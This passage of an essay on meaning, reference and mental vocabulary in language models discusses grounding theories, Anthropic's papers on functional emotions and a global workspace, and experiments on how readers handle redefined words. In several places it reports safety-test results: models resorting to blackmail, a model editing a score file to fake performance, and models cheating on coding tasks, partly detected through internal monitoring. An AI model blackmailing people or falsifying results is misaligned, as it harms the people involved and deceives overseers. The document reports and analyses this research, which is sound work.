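- **The developers.** A precise thermometer can report a temperature nobody has thought about, because its makers intended its readings to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model to calculate the probabilities of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second team's model could refer.
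- **The user.** The person who wrote the prompt may intend the name to refer to whoever best fits the facts. But suppose a random process happened to generate the same prompt. The name in the answer would seem to refer just as well, although no user intended anything.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option. But a sentence that the wind writes in sand is just as readable as one that a person writes, and only the person's sentence seems to mean something by itself.

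They think it is simpler to say the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Attributing this intention to the model also helps predict how it would answer further questions about Starlight. Anyone who gives some credence to an interpretational view of the mind should therefore take these cases as some evidence that models have intentions.

The argument assumes that the invented name has a definite referent, which is less clear than it looks. Saint-Just, Robespierre's ally, also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the same purge. The most famous pamphlet about the third estate was by Sieyès, who survived. Mistakes like this do no harm with an old name, because its history fixes the referent, as it does for Luke's "Peano", but a new name has no such history. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, something must have picked him out, and it might be a state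 inside GPT-4 that was already specific to him when the model wrote the name. If there was no such state, the text may be a loose description that fits several people. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that a defender of the library view could deny that such names refer, though this means rejecting an appearance of meaning that the view otherwise respects.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside an AI system could mean anything without a person to interpret them. He compared the system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more symbols and never to the things they stand for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) asks the same question about the vectors in a language model. It points out that training places the vectors of words used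 in similar contexts close together, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols in a dictionary. But this similarity also comes from text, and it is still unclear how a vector could be about a dog.

They distinguish five things that people call grounding. We can use the word "dog" to illustrate them:

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to what it stands for, in this case dogs.
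- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it to perception and movement, such as the look of a dog or the act of stroking one.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to other words, such as "animal" and "bark".
- **Communicative grounding** is the work that two people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other, for example about which dog they mean.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects it to stored knowledge, for instance that dogs descend from wolves.

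Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding is essential to the problem. Relations between words can't replace it. Twin Earth also suggests this, since "water" has the same relations to other words on both planets but refers to different substances. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend a different view, that meaning consists in relations among concepts. On that view, a model could use words meaningfully without any contact with what they refer to, but whether the model's own words refer would still be an open question.

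The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), draws two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Text can satisfy the information condition because people who live in the world wrote it. In a summary for a philosophy blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people also depend on indirect links when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books, though a language model depends on them completely.

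For the selection condition, they rely mainly on the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If that training rewards accurate answers, then states that carry accurate information about the world survive because they carry it. Suppose a state makes a model answer that Paris is in France. The state carries information both about Paris and about what people write about Paris, so the distality problem arises again. Training for accuracy gives us a reason to say the state is about the city rather than the texts, since an answer that matched the texts but not the facts would count as a failure.

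How strong this reason is depends on the training, since human ratings could also select for states that track what raters believe. Lederman and Mahowald object that if reference depends on training with human ratings, there is a sharp divide between chatbots and earlier versions of the same models, whose text seems just as meaningful. Coelho Mollo and Millière now argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough for reference. Their best case is a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. Researchers have found that such models encode the board position in a way that affects their output, and tracking the position is useful because it determines which moves are legal. The argument is harder to extend to ordinary text, because the true sentence is often not the likely one.

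On this account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer to things in the world. A model that takes in images may still represent only patterns of pixels if its training didn't select for more than that. Attaching a language model to a robot whose limbs another system controls doesn't make the model's states refer to anything new. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, more interesting, because their training selects for states that help the robot act successfully.

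A commenter on the summary objected that people also tune the internal states of a simple automatic controller so that it behaves successfully. If such tuning is enough for reference, an oven's controller has states that refer to temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they deny that reference requires a mind or understanding, but it shows that their claim about language models is modest.

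*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it would let us explain some of a model's false statements as mistakes about the world. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects more broadly that philosophers who propose conditions for grounding only add another description of how representations relate to things, and that describing grounding doesn't produce it. This seems to miss the point of Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, which is that a state refers if it meets the conditions, whether or not anyone describes them, just as food nourishes people who have never heard of digestion.

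They also raise the possibility that a model's states divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts, because its history of selection is so unlike ours. This matters for labeling features, since a state that researchers call "dog" could refer to something other than dogs.

### Referential profiles

Rhee accepts that training text connects a model to the world but thinks that both externalists and Coelho Mollo and Millière treat reference too simply, as a link between a word and a thing. He argues that we can't observe this link in other people, and that we judge whether someone is referring to Paris by what she can do with the word. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and associations a referential profile. In people it also includes memories, perceptions and feelings, which he says models lack.

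Rhee lists abilities that others could test, though he doesn't propose a numerical measure or run an experiment. A speaker with a good profile for "Paris" can use the word in different contexts, distinguish the French capital from Paris, Texas, paraphrase claims about it, answer relevant questions, accept correction, and stay on topic as a conversation develops. On his view, a model that did all this would have inherited part of a human profile in numerical form. When a model writes something fluent but false, the context has often activated the wrong profile.

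These tests would measure something useful, but not what fixes the referent. Luke would fail most of them for "Peano", but his word still refers to Peano. Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth would do equally well on tests for "water" while referring to different liquids. Rhee still treats the historical chain as the source of reference, so his proposal works best as an account of how a model's inherited reference guides what it writes.

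### Items in the prompt and things in the world

Rhee reads several interpretability results, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, as evidence of reference. He points out that the model receives the bridge's name as several tokens, yet the name activates a single direction. He takes this and the steering result as a strong reason to say that models have a kind of reference of their own, derived from human language. But if the direction refers to the bridge, it does so partly because of how people used the name in the training text, and steering doesn't test that.

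Rhee also discusses a 2022 study by Dai and colleagues, who looked for what they called "knowledge neurons" in BERT. They gave the model sentences with a word missing, such as one about the country whose capital is Paris, and identified neurons whose activity correlated with the model expressing the right fact. They also tried changing or erasing facts through those neurons. Rhee emphasises that the same fact can be worded in different ways, so the neurons aren't tied to one phrase. The word "knowledge" suggests a relation to the actual Paris, but the experiments measured which words the model supplied. The description of the results in terms of reference is Rhee's.

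Other experiments involve names and entities but concern nothing outside the prompt. In the Pythia experiments with Juana and Kristi, the variable researchers looked for recorded only the giver's place in the order of names. Juana and Kristi needn't exist, and the variable would have the same value for any other pair of names in the same order. When McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, they likewise changed which character in a sentence had a property. If we say such a state "refers to the lawyer", we mean that the model connects it with one noun in the text and not another.

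This is still a substantial ability, and a model needs it to follow a story. Readers do something similar when they keep track of who "she" is in a novel without supposing that the woman is real. The board-game models fall in between, because their states track a position that the listed moves determine, whether or not anyone has played the game on a real board. With the picture made of keyboard characters, the item in the conversation is itself the thing in the world, so a state that tracked one part of the picture could refer to it without any chain leading back through the training text.

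We can't determine what a model's words and internal states refer to outside the conversation just by looking inside the model. Imagine two identical language models trained on text that matches character for character, one on text from Earth and the other on text from Twin Earth. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both models. If externalists are right, the word "water" refers to H₂O in the output of one and to XYZ in the output of the other. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, their internal states could differ in the same way. To find out what such a state refers to, researchers therefore also need to know where the training text came from and what the training selected for.

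## Two papers that give mental words a functional definition

What an internal state refers to may depend on its history, but researchers can define a name for the state by what it does, without knowing that history. Two papers that Anthropic published in 2026 define mental words this way. In April, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions". In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argued that several Claude models have a small set of internal states that work somewhat like conscious thoughts. After defining their main terms, both papers describe their results in ordinary psychological language, though neither claims that the models experience anything.

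### What makes an emotion "functional"

Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion", and require that internal representations of emotion concepts mediate these patterns. A model that wrote "I'm desperate!" only because it was copying a script would not qualify, since no state for desperation would have produced the words. Nor would a model that had such a state if the state never affected its output. Of the four readings of "the model represents desperation", the definition requires the causal one to be true and leaves open whether the psychological one is.

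Philosophers often use "functional" more strictly, so that a state's function includes everything that normally causes it, everything it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Sofroniew and colleagues require only that the model behave as a person with the emotion might, and say that the mechanism may be quite different. Goldenberg's objection that Claude's states don't reorganise attention and motivation therefore counts against functional emotions in the strict sense, but not in the paper's sense.

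### From stories to vectors

The team began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. The topics included a chef receiving a harsh review and a tenant receiving an eviction notice. The team instructed the model never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts.

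The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They then subtracted the average across all emotions. Because the stories for every emotion covered the same topics, this should remove the effect of a topic such as eviction and leave the effect of the emotion. Finally, they removed the directions that accounted for half the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text.

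The resulting "desperate" vector might capture the concept of desperation, or little more than the vocabulary of stories about desperate people. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested the second possibility by repeating the procedure with fixed word vectors, which are the same in every context, instead of a language model's activations. Averaging these vectors over each story identified the right emotion out of 12 in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Even when the emotion word is banned, the other words in a story evidently still help identify the emotion.

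The original stories aren't public, so this tests the method, not Claude's own vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues also report a result that is hard to explain by vocabulary. They gave the model messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. An average of fixed word vectors should barely change when one number does. The steering results don't depend on the decoding evidence.

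### Choosing between activities

To test whether the vectors affect what the model prefers, the researchers paired each of 64 activities with every other one. They presented each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons, asked the model to choose (A) or (B), and recorded which letter it gave the higher probability. They then converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

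Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured each emotion vector on the words that described it. The activity's Elo score had a correlation of 0.71 with the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with the "hostile" vector. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfect line, and −1 that one fell as the other rose.)

The next experiment tested whether the vectors cause the preferences. The team steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the average score of the steered activities by 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the scores work like chess ratings, an activity that used to win half its comparisons against another would win 77% with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, the shift in score correlated at 0.85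 with the vector's original correlation with preference.

That last figure is better evidence than a single successful steering experiment, because the researchers measured the correlations before they steered, and the correlations predicted which vectors would raise the scores and roughly by how much.

It is less clear that the result concerns the model's own feelings. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words for an activity may have much the same effect as describing the activity as blissful. The model would then choose the more attractive description, and the vector would represent how pleasant the activity is, not any pleasure the model takes in it. The steering was also ten times as strong as the steering that raised the blackmail rate to 72%, at half the typical length of an activation. The model had similar preferences before it was trained to be an assistant, apart from a weaker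 aversion to harmful tasks, so many of its preferences may come from the human writing it learned to predict.

### Whose emotion, and for how long

Sofroniew and colleagues found vectors in Claude that track the emotion relevant at each point in the text. They found no lasting emotional state like that of a person who has just had devastating news and stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

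One experiment used messages from users whose feelings differed from the tone one would expect in the reply. The vectors' readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with those at the start of the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. The readings at the start of the turn had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply itself, so the vectors at that position seem to reflect the tone of what the model is about to write.

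The researchers also looked for vectors specific to the assistant. They found one set for the speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. Both sets worked the same way for the user, the assistant, and characters called Person 1 and Person 2. *Functional Emotion Without Character* describes the evidence as being about emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

Finally, they trained a probe to detect a lasting emotion directly, using dialogues in which a speaker expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of test cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little emotional content, so the team concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

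They don't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed. A language model can also use earlier text whenever it writes a token, so it could keep a consistent tone by repeatedly retrieving the same emotion concept.

When we call someone desperate, we normally mean that she has a condition of her own that lasts for a while. In the blackmail transcript, the "desperate" vector first rose sharply at an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep his affair quiet. It was high again when the assistant reasoned its way to blackmail. The same vector tracked the executive's desperation in text the model was given, and then the assistant's in text the model wrote.

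### A state defined by what it disposes the model to say

The workspace paper starts from a distinction in human psychology. Much of the brain's work, such as adjusting posture, happens without our awareness. Other information we can put into words, hold in mind and reason with, and philosophers call this information access-conscious. Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences, and philosophers disagree about whether access consciousness implies it. The paper says "we take no position on this issue" and studies only access consciousness.

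Global workspace theory is a neuroscientific account of access. It holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace from which all of them can read. To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers first needed to find states that the model could put into words. They did this with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

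J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here, h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ for position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the last vector before the output, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much each number in the last vector would change if we slightly changed each number in the earlier one. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one grid of numbers per layer. Combining that grid with the model's fixed word vectors gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at that layer.

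Suppose activations have only two numbers, the direction for "soccer" is [2, 0], and the direction for "rugby" is [1, 2]. The first direction means that a small increase in the first number raises the eventual score for "soccer" by twice as much, on average, and that the second number has no effect on it. For the activation [7, 2], "soccer" scores 14 and "rugby" scores 11, so the lens lists "soccer" first. (The real method also rescales the vector before scoring it.)

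Researchers can use the same directions to intervene on the activation. The activation [7, 2] is three times the "soccer" direction plus one times the "rugby" direction. Swapping the two amounts gives [5, 6], and "rugby" now leads "soccer" 17 to 10. In a real model, the swap leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

A state might raise a word's score in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts dilutes such effects, leaving a general tendency. The paper describes the lens's output as the words an activation is "on average across contexts, disposed to make the model say". An activation can have this disposition even when the model doesn't say the word, just as salt is soluble even when it is dry. In one experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and they added the "lightning" direction while it read this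 message. The model said "lightning" only when it came to report the thought.

The two papers therefore label states in opposite ways. The "desperate" vector gets its name from the texts that produce it, whereas a J-lens direction gets its name from the word it makes more likely. With the second method, nobody has to look at examples and think of a label. But a state that disposes the model to say "spider" could be about spiders, about the word, or about webs. If the state occurred while the model was reading about a crab, the lens would still label it "spider". We would need one of the standards of error discussed earlier to call that a mistake, because the disposition alone doesn't provide one.

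### Five properties of a workspace

The researchers call the set of activations that combine a small number of J-lens directions, usually 25 at most, the J-space. They test it for five properties that they associate with conscious access in people:

| Property | Example | Wider result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report: the model can say what is there | After the model silently picks a sport, swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" makes it name rugby | The new item reached the model's five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
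| Directed modulation: the model can change it on request | Told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model has "orange" at the top of the lens's list | When told to ignore something, the model has it in the J-space less often than when told to think about it, but more often than when nobody mentions it |
| Internal reasoning: the model uses it for intermediate steps | Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 6 instead of 8 after a swap of "spider" for "ant" | Such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 |
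| Flexible generalisation: one state serves many tasks | Swapping "France" for "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent | 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength |
| Selectivity: routine processing doesn't need it | After a swap of "Spanish" for "French", the model says a Spanish passage is French but continues it in fluent Spanish | Suppressing the strongest J-lens directions reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero but hardly affected judgements of sentiment |

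The first property is almost guaranteed, since the lens is built to find states that affect the model's output. The workspace paper acknowledges this. Its further tests therefore matter more. In one, the researchers used a different method to find the model's state for a concept, then split that state into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only about 6% or 7% of the state's variation, yet swapping it put the new answer among the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part at the same strength.

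The reasoning results are more surprising because "spider" never appears in the model's output. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to produce the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction already contains some of the direction for "8".

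The evidence for flexible generalisation is the weakest. The swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its states for them may not align with the directions for single words.

The researchers don't claim to have found everything the theory describes in brains. They found no clearly separate specialised processes, and the sharing they found in Claude happens within a single pass through the network, whereas signals in the brain loop back through the same circuits. One result does resemble the theory's prediction that processing of an ambiguous input will suddenly settle on one interpretation. When the researchers blended the vectors for two country names, activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, they jumped to one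 country or the other.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the summary for general readers, lists the outside experts the company invited to comment. It points readers to the commentary by neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache for an independent view of what the work means for neuroscience. With Jean-Pierre Changeux, they developed the version of workspace theory that inspired much of the work. Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, and Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, which is especially useful because outsiders can't examine Claude's activations. His replication helps show whether the lens works, but not whether "thought" is the right word for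 what it finds.

### Thoughts, intentions and reactions

The workspace paper sets experience aside, then promises "a window into a model's thought processes" and reports "internal signatures of their intentions" in two models trained to misbehave. It treats the word "panic" in the lens's output as an emotional reaction. Sofroniew and colleagues title one passage "Happiness when able to help", and in another they propose training models for "healthier psychology".

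We can translate some of this language back into the definitions. If a "thought" is a state in the J-space, then "the model had a thought about spiders" means that the model had a state that it could report and reason with, and that disposed it to say "spider". "Intention" is harder to translate because neither paper gives it a functional definition.

The workspace researchers describe a case from the safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Someone asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. The lens's output included "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers and "realistic" as it decided on the edit. The researchers think this probably indicates an intent to make the numbers look plausible.

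But in another test, "fake" and "fraud" appeared while Claude Opus 4.5 was reading search results that someone else had fabricated. The words reflected the model's recognition of a deception, not a plan to commit one. The lens produces a list of words that doesn't show who is doing what to whom, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans* raises the same problem. In the first test, we have good reason to suspect the model mainly because it edited the file.

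One of the misbehaving models had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Even on ordinary requests for code, "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared at the start of its replies, while an ordinary model showed almost none of these words. The researchers also found the words at an earlier stage, when the model had trained on documents describing ways to cheat but had not yet received any reward for cheating. A learned association between coding and cheating would explain this at least as well as an intention to cheat.

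The evidence for reactions is similar. The researchers told the model not to think about a subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out a sentence. The forbidden subject nearly always appeared in the lens's output. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared, before or after that training, when the model was told to think about the subject.

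The researchers tentatively take this as a sign that the model registers its own lapse, but they note that the words might be a response to the instruction itself. Trials in which the model suppressed the subject would help distinguish these explanations, but it hardly ever did so with these prompts.

### What changes between paper and summary

Anthropic's summaries keep the qualifications about experience but often leave out the limits of particular results.

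| Subject | Paper | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model feels anything | The results don't show that it does | Kept in both summaries |
| Steering towards blackmail | The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 | Kept |
| Swapping "France" for "China" | It worked, but only 40% of such swaps did at normal strength | Gives only the successful example |
| Blackmail when the model no longer suspects a test | 13 of 180 runs | "some of the time" |
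| "Damn" after a forbidden thought | Possibly a response to the instruction | "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse" |
| Deception words in the cheating model | Already present before any reward for cheating | The model's "malicious goal was evident" |

In the blackmail experiment, the workspace researchers removed Sonnet 4.5's directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Before the change, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Afterwards it did so in 7% of runs, and in most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds. In its summary, Anthropic accurately says that the earlier good behaviour may have depended "in part" on the model's suspicions, but a reader who doesn't know the 7% figure could easily imagine a much larger effect.

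The summary of the emotion paper also differs from the full paper on whose emotions the vectors represent. In the summary, Sofroniew and colleagues write that when Claude writes a story, the vectors track a character's emotions, but may "return to representing Claude's" at the end. This assumes that Claude has emotions. In the full paper, the vectors apply equally to the assistant, the user and anyone in a story.

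In the workspace summary, Anthropic writes that researchers can now distinguish the decisions Claude made deliberately from those that happened automatically. The workspace paper more cautiously suggests defining a model's "automatic" processing as whatever doesn't depend on the J-space, and says this only partly matches what is automatic in people.

The workspace summary is otherwise clear. It explains the difference between access and experience at length, expresses doubt that any experiment could settle whether Claude has experiences, and describes several ways Claude's workspace differs from the brain's.

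### Reasons for using mental words

Sofroniew and colleagues use psychological words mainly because they help people predict what a model will do. They accept that treating AI systems as human can lead to misplaced trust, but argue that refusing to use psychological vocabulary would make researchers miss important behaviour. In one set of tests, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they strengthened it. Someone who knew only the vector's name could have guessed the direction of the effect. In one transcript, the model cheated after such steering without writing anything that sounded desperate, so someone reading only the text would have had no warning.

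The names are less helpful elsewhere. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, and steering away from "nervous" increased it. We can explain each result in human terms after seeing it, but predicting it is harder. Researchers could test how helpful the names are by asking people to predict the effects from the names alone.

Philosophers who share Dennett's interpretational view of belief would give successful prediction more weight. They would treat mental words as more than convenient shorthand if those words helped us predict a model's behavior well enough.

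A second reason is that a state in a model may have the same role as a state in a person. This reason is strongest for access consciousness, because philosophers had already defined it by its role in report, reasoning and the control of action. If the J-space has that role, the term applies to it without a new definition. "Desperate" is a harder case because its ordinary meaning includes how desperation feels.

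The researchers also argue that the assistant is a character. A language model learns to write many characters, and further training teaches it to play this one. We say that Hamlet hesitates without supposing that he has a mind, and we can predict what he does next better with mental words than without them. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore say that the model exhibits functional emotions "in its role playing the Assistant character". They argue that these emotions still matter. Unlike Hamlet, a deployed assistant can send emails, and it may send a threatening one if the character it plays is desperate.

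This justifies using mental words for the character, but not for the network that writes it, since an author can be calm while writing a convincingly desperate character.

The last reason is a lack of good alternatives. "The direction we get by averaging activations over stories about desperate characters" is accurate but too long to use in every sentence. An invented name such as "state D" would avoid unwanted associations, but it would lose the connection with drastic action that makes "desperate" informative. For emotions, "the 'desperate' vector" is a reasonable compromise, and the paper uses it most of the time. A compromise for "thought" is harder to find. "J-space contents" is precise, but readers who haven't learned how the lens works won't understand it.

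## Whether definitions stop readers from inferring a mind

A definition of "desperate" can prevent a wrong conclusion only if readers keep using that definition as they read on. Critics have doubted for fifty years that readers do so, and some also doubt that researchers do.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) quotes his warning that such names could mislead many people, above all the programmer. McDermott advised programmers to use a meaningless name such as G0034 instead, and then see whether they could still convince themselves or anyone else that the part implemented some of understanding.

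Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, find the same habit in newer research, including their own. They object to "suggestive definitions", which give a technical meaning to a word that already has a richer one and so bring in its everyday associations without an argument. Their examples include "thought vectors", "the consciousness prior", and a technique that Lipton himself named "fear". The term "reading comprehension" once referred to a grand challenge for AI, and now it means making accurate predictions on certain datasets. Chen, Bolton and Manning examined one of these datasets in 2016 and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of its questions. Only 2% required more than one, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors.

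Lipton and Steinhardt don't want to ban such terms, because a properly qualified one can show where an idea came from. But people who repeat a claim often drop its qualifications. Kaiming He and colleagues limited a claim of human-level performance to one image-classification task, and popular articles still described image classifiers as generally better than people.

LaCroix and colleagues make a harsher charge. They coin the word "glosslighting" for using a redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while keeping the narrow definition available as a defence. One of their examples is a well-known paper by Wei and colleagues about prompting language models to write out intermediate steps before an answer. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is actually reasoning, but their title says that such prompting "elicits reasoning".

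LaCroix and colleagues think the charge holds even without bad intentions, as long as authors could foresee the misreading and publishers, investors and the press reward it. They also think that scare quotes, caveats and footnotes don't remove the authors' responsibility. By that standard, even defining "functional emotions" carefully might not excuse using the phrase.

Critics who say definitions don't stop readers from inferring a mind rely mainly on headlines, company announcements and the history of particular words. This evidence shows that people use "hallucination" and "agent" loosely, but a journalist who does so may never have seen a definition. We need experiments on readers to find out whether definitions work for the people who read them.

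### Reasoning with a word in a new sense

Fischer (2020), in *Conceptual control*, asks how well people can reason with a familiar word after someone has given it a new sense. He calls this ability conceptual control and reviews experiments that suggest it is incomplete.

Within about a quarter of a second, a word brings to mind typical features of what it usually stands for. "Tomato", for example, makes us think of something red. If the context rules a feature out, we can usually drop it within a second, before it affects our judgement.

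Verbs such as "see" cause more trouble. If Jack sees a dog, he knows that it is there, and it is in front of him. If Jack sees Jane's point, only the part about knowing applies, so we have to keep that part and suppress the rest. Fischer argues that we can't fully suppress it when three conditions hold:

- One sense of the word is far more prominent than all the others.
- We understand the new sense by reusing what we associate with the prominent one and suppressing whatever doesn't apply.
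- The features we have to suppress usually occur together with the ones we have to keep.

Some of the experiments used sentences such as "Joe sees the problems that lie ahead" and "Jack sees the problems he left behind". We generally know the past better than the future, and people who rated plain paraphrases found it more plausible that Jack knows what problems he had than that Joe knows what problems he will have. But when the sentences used "sees", participants found the one about Joe more plausible. Their pupils also dilated, and they read more slowly, when the problems were behind the person. They seemed unable to set aside the idea that people see what is in front of them, although people in a preliminary study had been confident that this inference usually fails in such cases.

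Fischer thinks the same thing can happen to an author who wrote the definition himself. In 1956 the philosopher A. J. Ayer introduced a special sense of "see" to discuss Macbeth's hallucination of a dagger. In this sense Macbeth saw a dagger although none was there, because "see" described only what his experience was like. Ayer then argued that Macbeth didn't see a physical dagger, since there wasn't one, and so must have seen something non-physical. But in the special sense Macbeth did see a physical dagger, because his experience was like that of seeing one. Ayer used the special sense to conclude that Macbeth saw something and the ordinary sense to conclude that it wasn't physical.

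One flawed argument doesn't prove that a psychological bias caused the flaw, since philosophers also equivocate for other reasons. Still, Ayer marked the special sense in the passage itself and later explained it in some detail, which is more than many interpretability papers do for "represents".

Anthropic's use of "desperate" seems to meet all three of Fischer's conditions. The everyday sense is far more prominent than the technical one. The technical sense keeps the link with drastic action but drops the feeling, and in people the two usually go together. If Fischer is right, readers will tend to keep inferring the feeling from the word even after accepting the definition. But none of the experiments he reviews used a technical term from AI, so this is only a prediction.

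Fischer also argues that a phrase such as "in a special sense" won't prevent these inferences. Such a phrase can help with a word like "bank", whose meanings are quite separate, by strengthening the less common one. With "see", readers have no separate meaning to strengthen, so they must suppress part of the one they already have. He derives this from his account of how the bias works and doesn't report an experiment that tested the effect of adding such a phrase.

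### When the context comes first

In the experiments with "see", the words that revealed the intended sense came after the verb. Readers may have started with the ordinary sense and failed to switch to the intended one. Defining a term before using it ought to make this mistake less likely.

Fischer, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Polysemes*, tested this in three experiments with three-sentence stories. In one story, some ships are waiting far out at sea, and they look small to Eve. The story ends with Eve thinking they were small in one version and big in the other. "They looked small to Eve" normally suggests that she believed they were small. But people know that distant ships look smaller than they are, so the story's first sentence should stop readers from inferring this. Readers who take the distance into account should find it at least as plausible that Eve thought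 the ships were big.

In the first experiment, 175 British graduates rated the stories online and, on average, found the "small" kind of ending more plausible. The context narrowed the gap between the two endings to 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 in stories whose first sentence didn't point either way. In the second experiment, 45 students read similar stories while a camera tracked their eyes. They also preferred the "small" kind of ending, and spent longer rereading parts of the story when it had the other kind. In the third, 48 students showed no preference on average in the stories like Eve's.

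Participants differed greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. The table shows how many followed the context, meaning they rated the "big" kind of ending at least as high as the other.

| Experiment | Other stories in the set | Participants who followed the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1, online | Context leaves the answer open | 64 of 175 (37%) |
| 2, laboratory | Things look as they are | 4 of 45 (9%) |
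| 3, laboratory | Context leaves the answer open | 26 of 48 (54%) |

The second and third experiments used the same stories about misleading appearances and differed only in the other stories mixed in. One added easy stories, such as one about a visitor who seems tall at the front door, and the other added harder ones, such as one about a dress that looks blue in odd lighting. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the harder stories made people think more carefully about all the stories.

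They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they treat it as a hypothesis. If the ratings in the third experiment were mostly noise, we would also expect about half the participants to fall on each side. But those who followed the context had spent longer rereading the verb, an average of 263 milliseconds compared with 202 for the others, which is some evidence against noise.

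A later experiment, reported in *The role of context on the suppression of belief inferences* (2026), independently supports the explanation. Its 99 participants rated the stories and took tests of how reflective they were and how well they could hold back an automatic response. Participants with higher test scores rated endings like "big" higher (a correlation of 0.27) and endings like "small" lower (−0.22). These correlations are weak, accounting for about 7% and 5% of the variation in the ratings.

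Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, which is that "They looked small to Eve. She thought they were big" reads oddly without a "but" between the sentences. However, readers may find it odd only because they expect Eve to believe what she sees.

Putting the context first therefore weakens an unwanted inference but doesn't reliably remove it, and the effect depends heavily on how carefully people read. The stories left readers to work out the intended sense themselves, so a paper that states its definition outright might prevent the inference more often.

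### Whether training helps

Interpretability researchers might reply that they write for experts. Philosophers are a good test case, since much of their training consists of distinguishing the senses of a word. *Philosophers' linguistic expertise* (Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot, 2022) compared 94 academic philosophers with 92 psychology undergraduates. Twenty-two of the philosophers specialised in perception and had a professional interest in words like "see".

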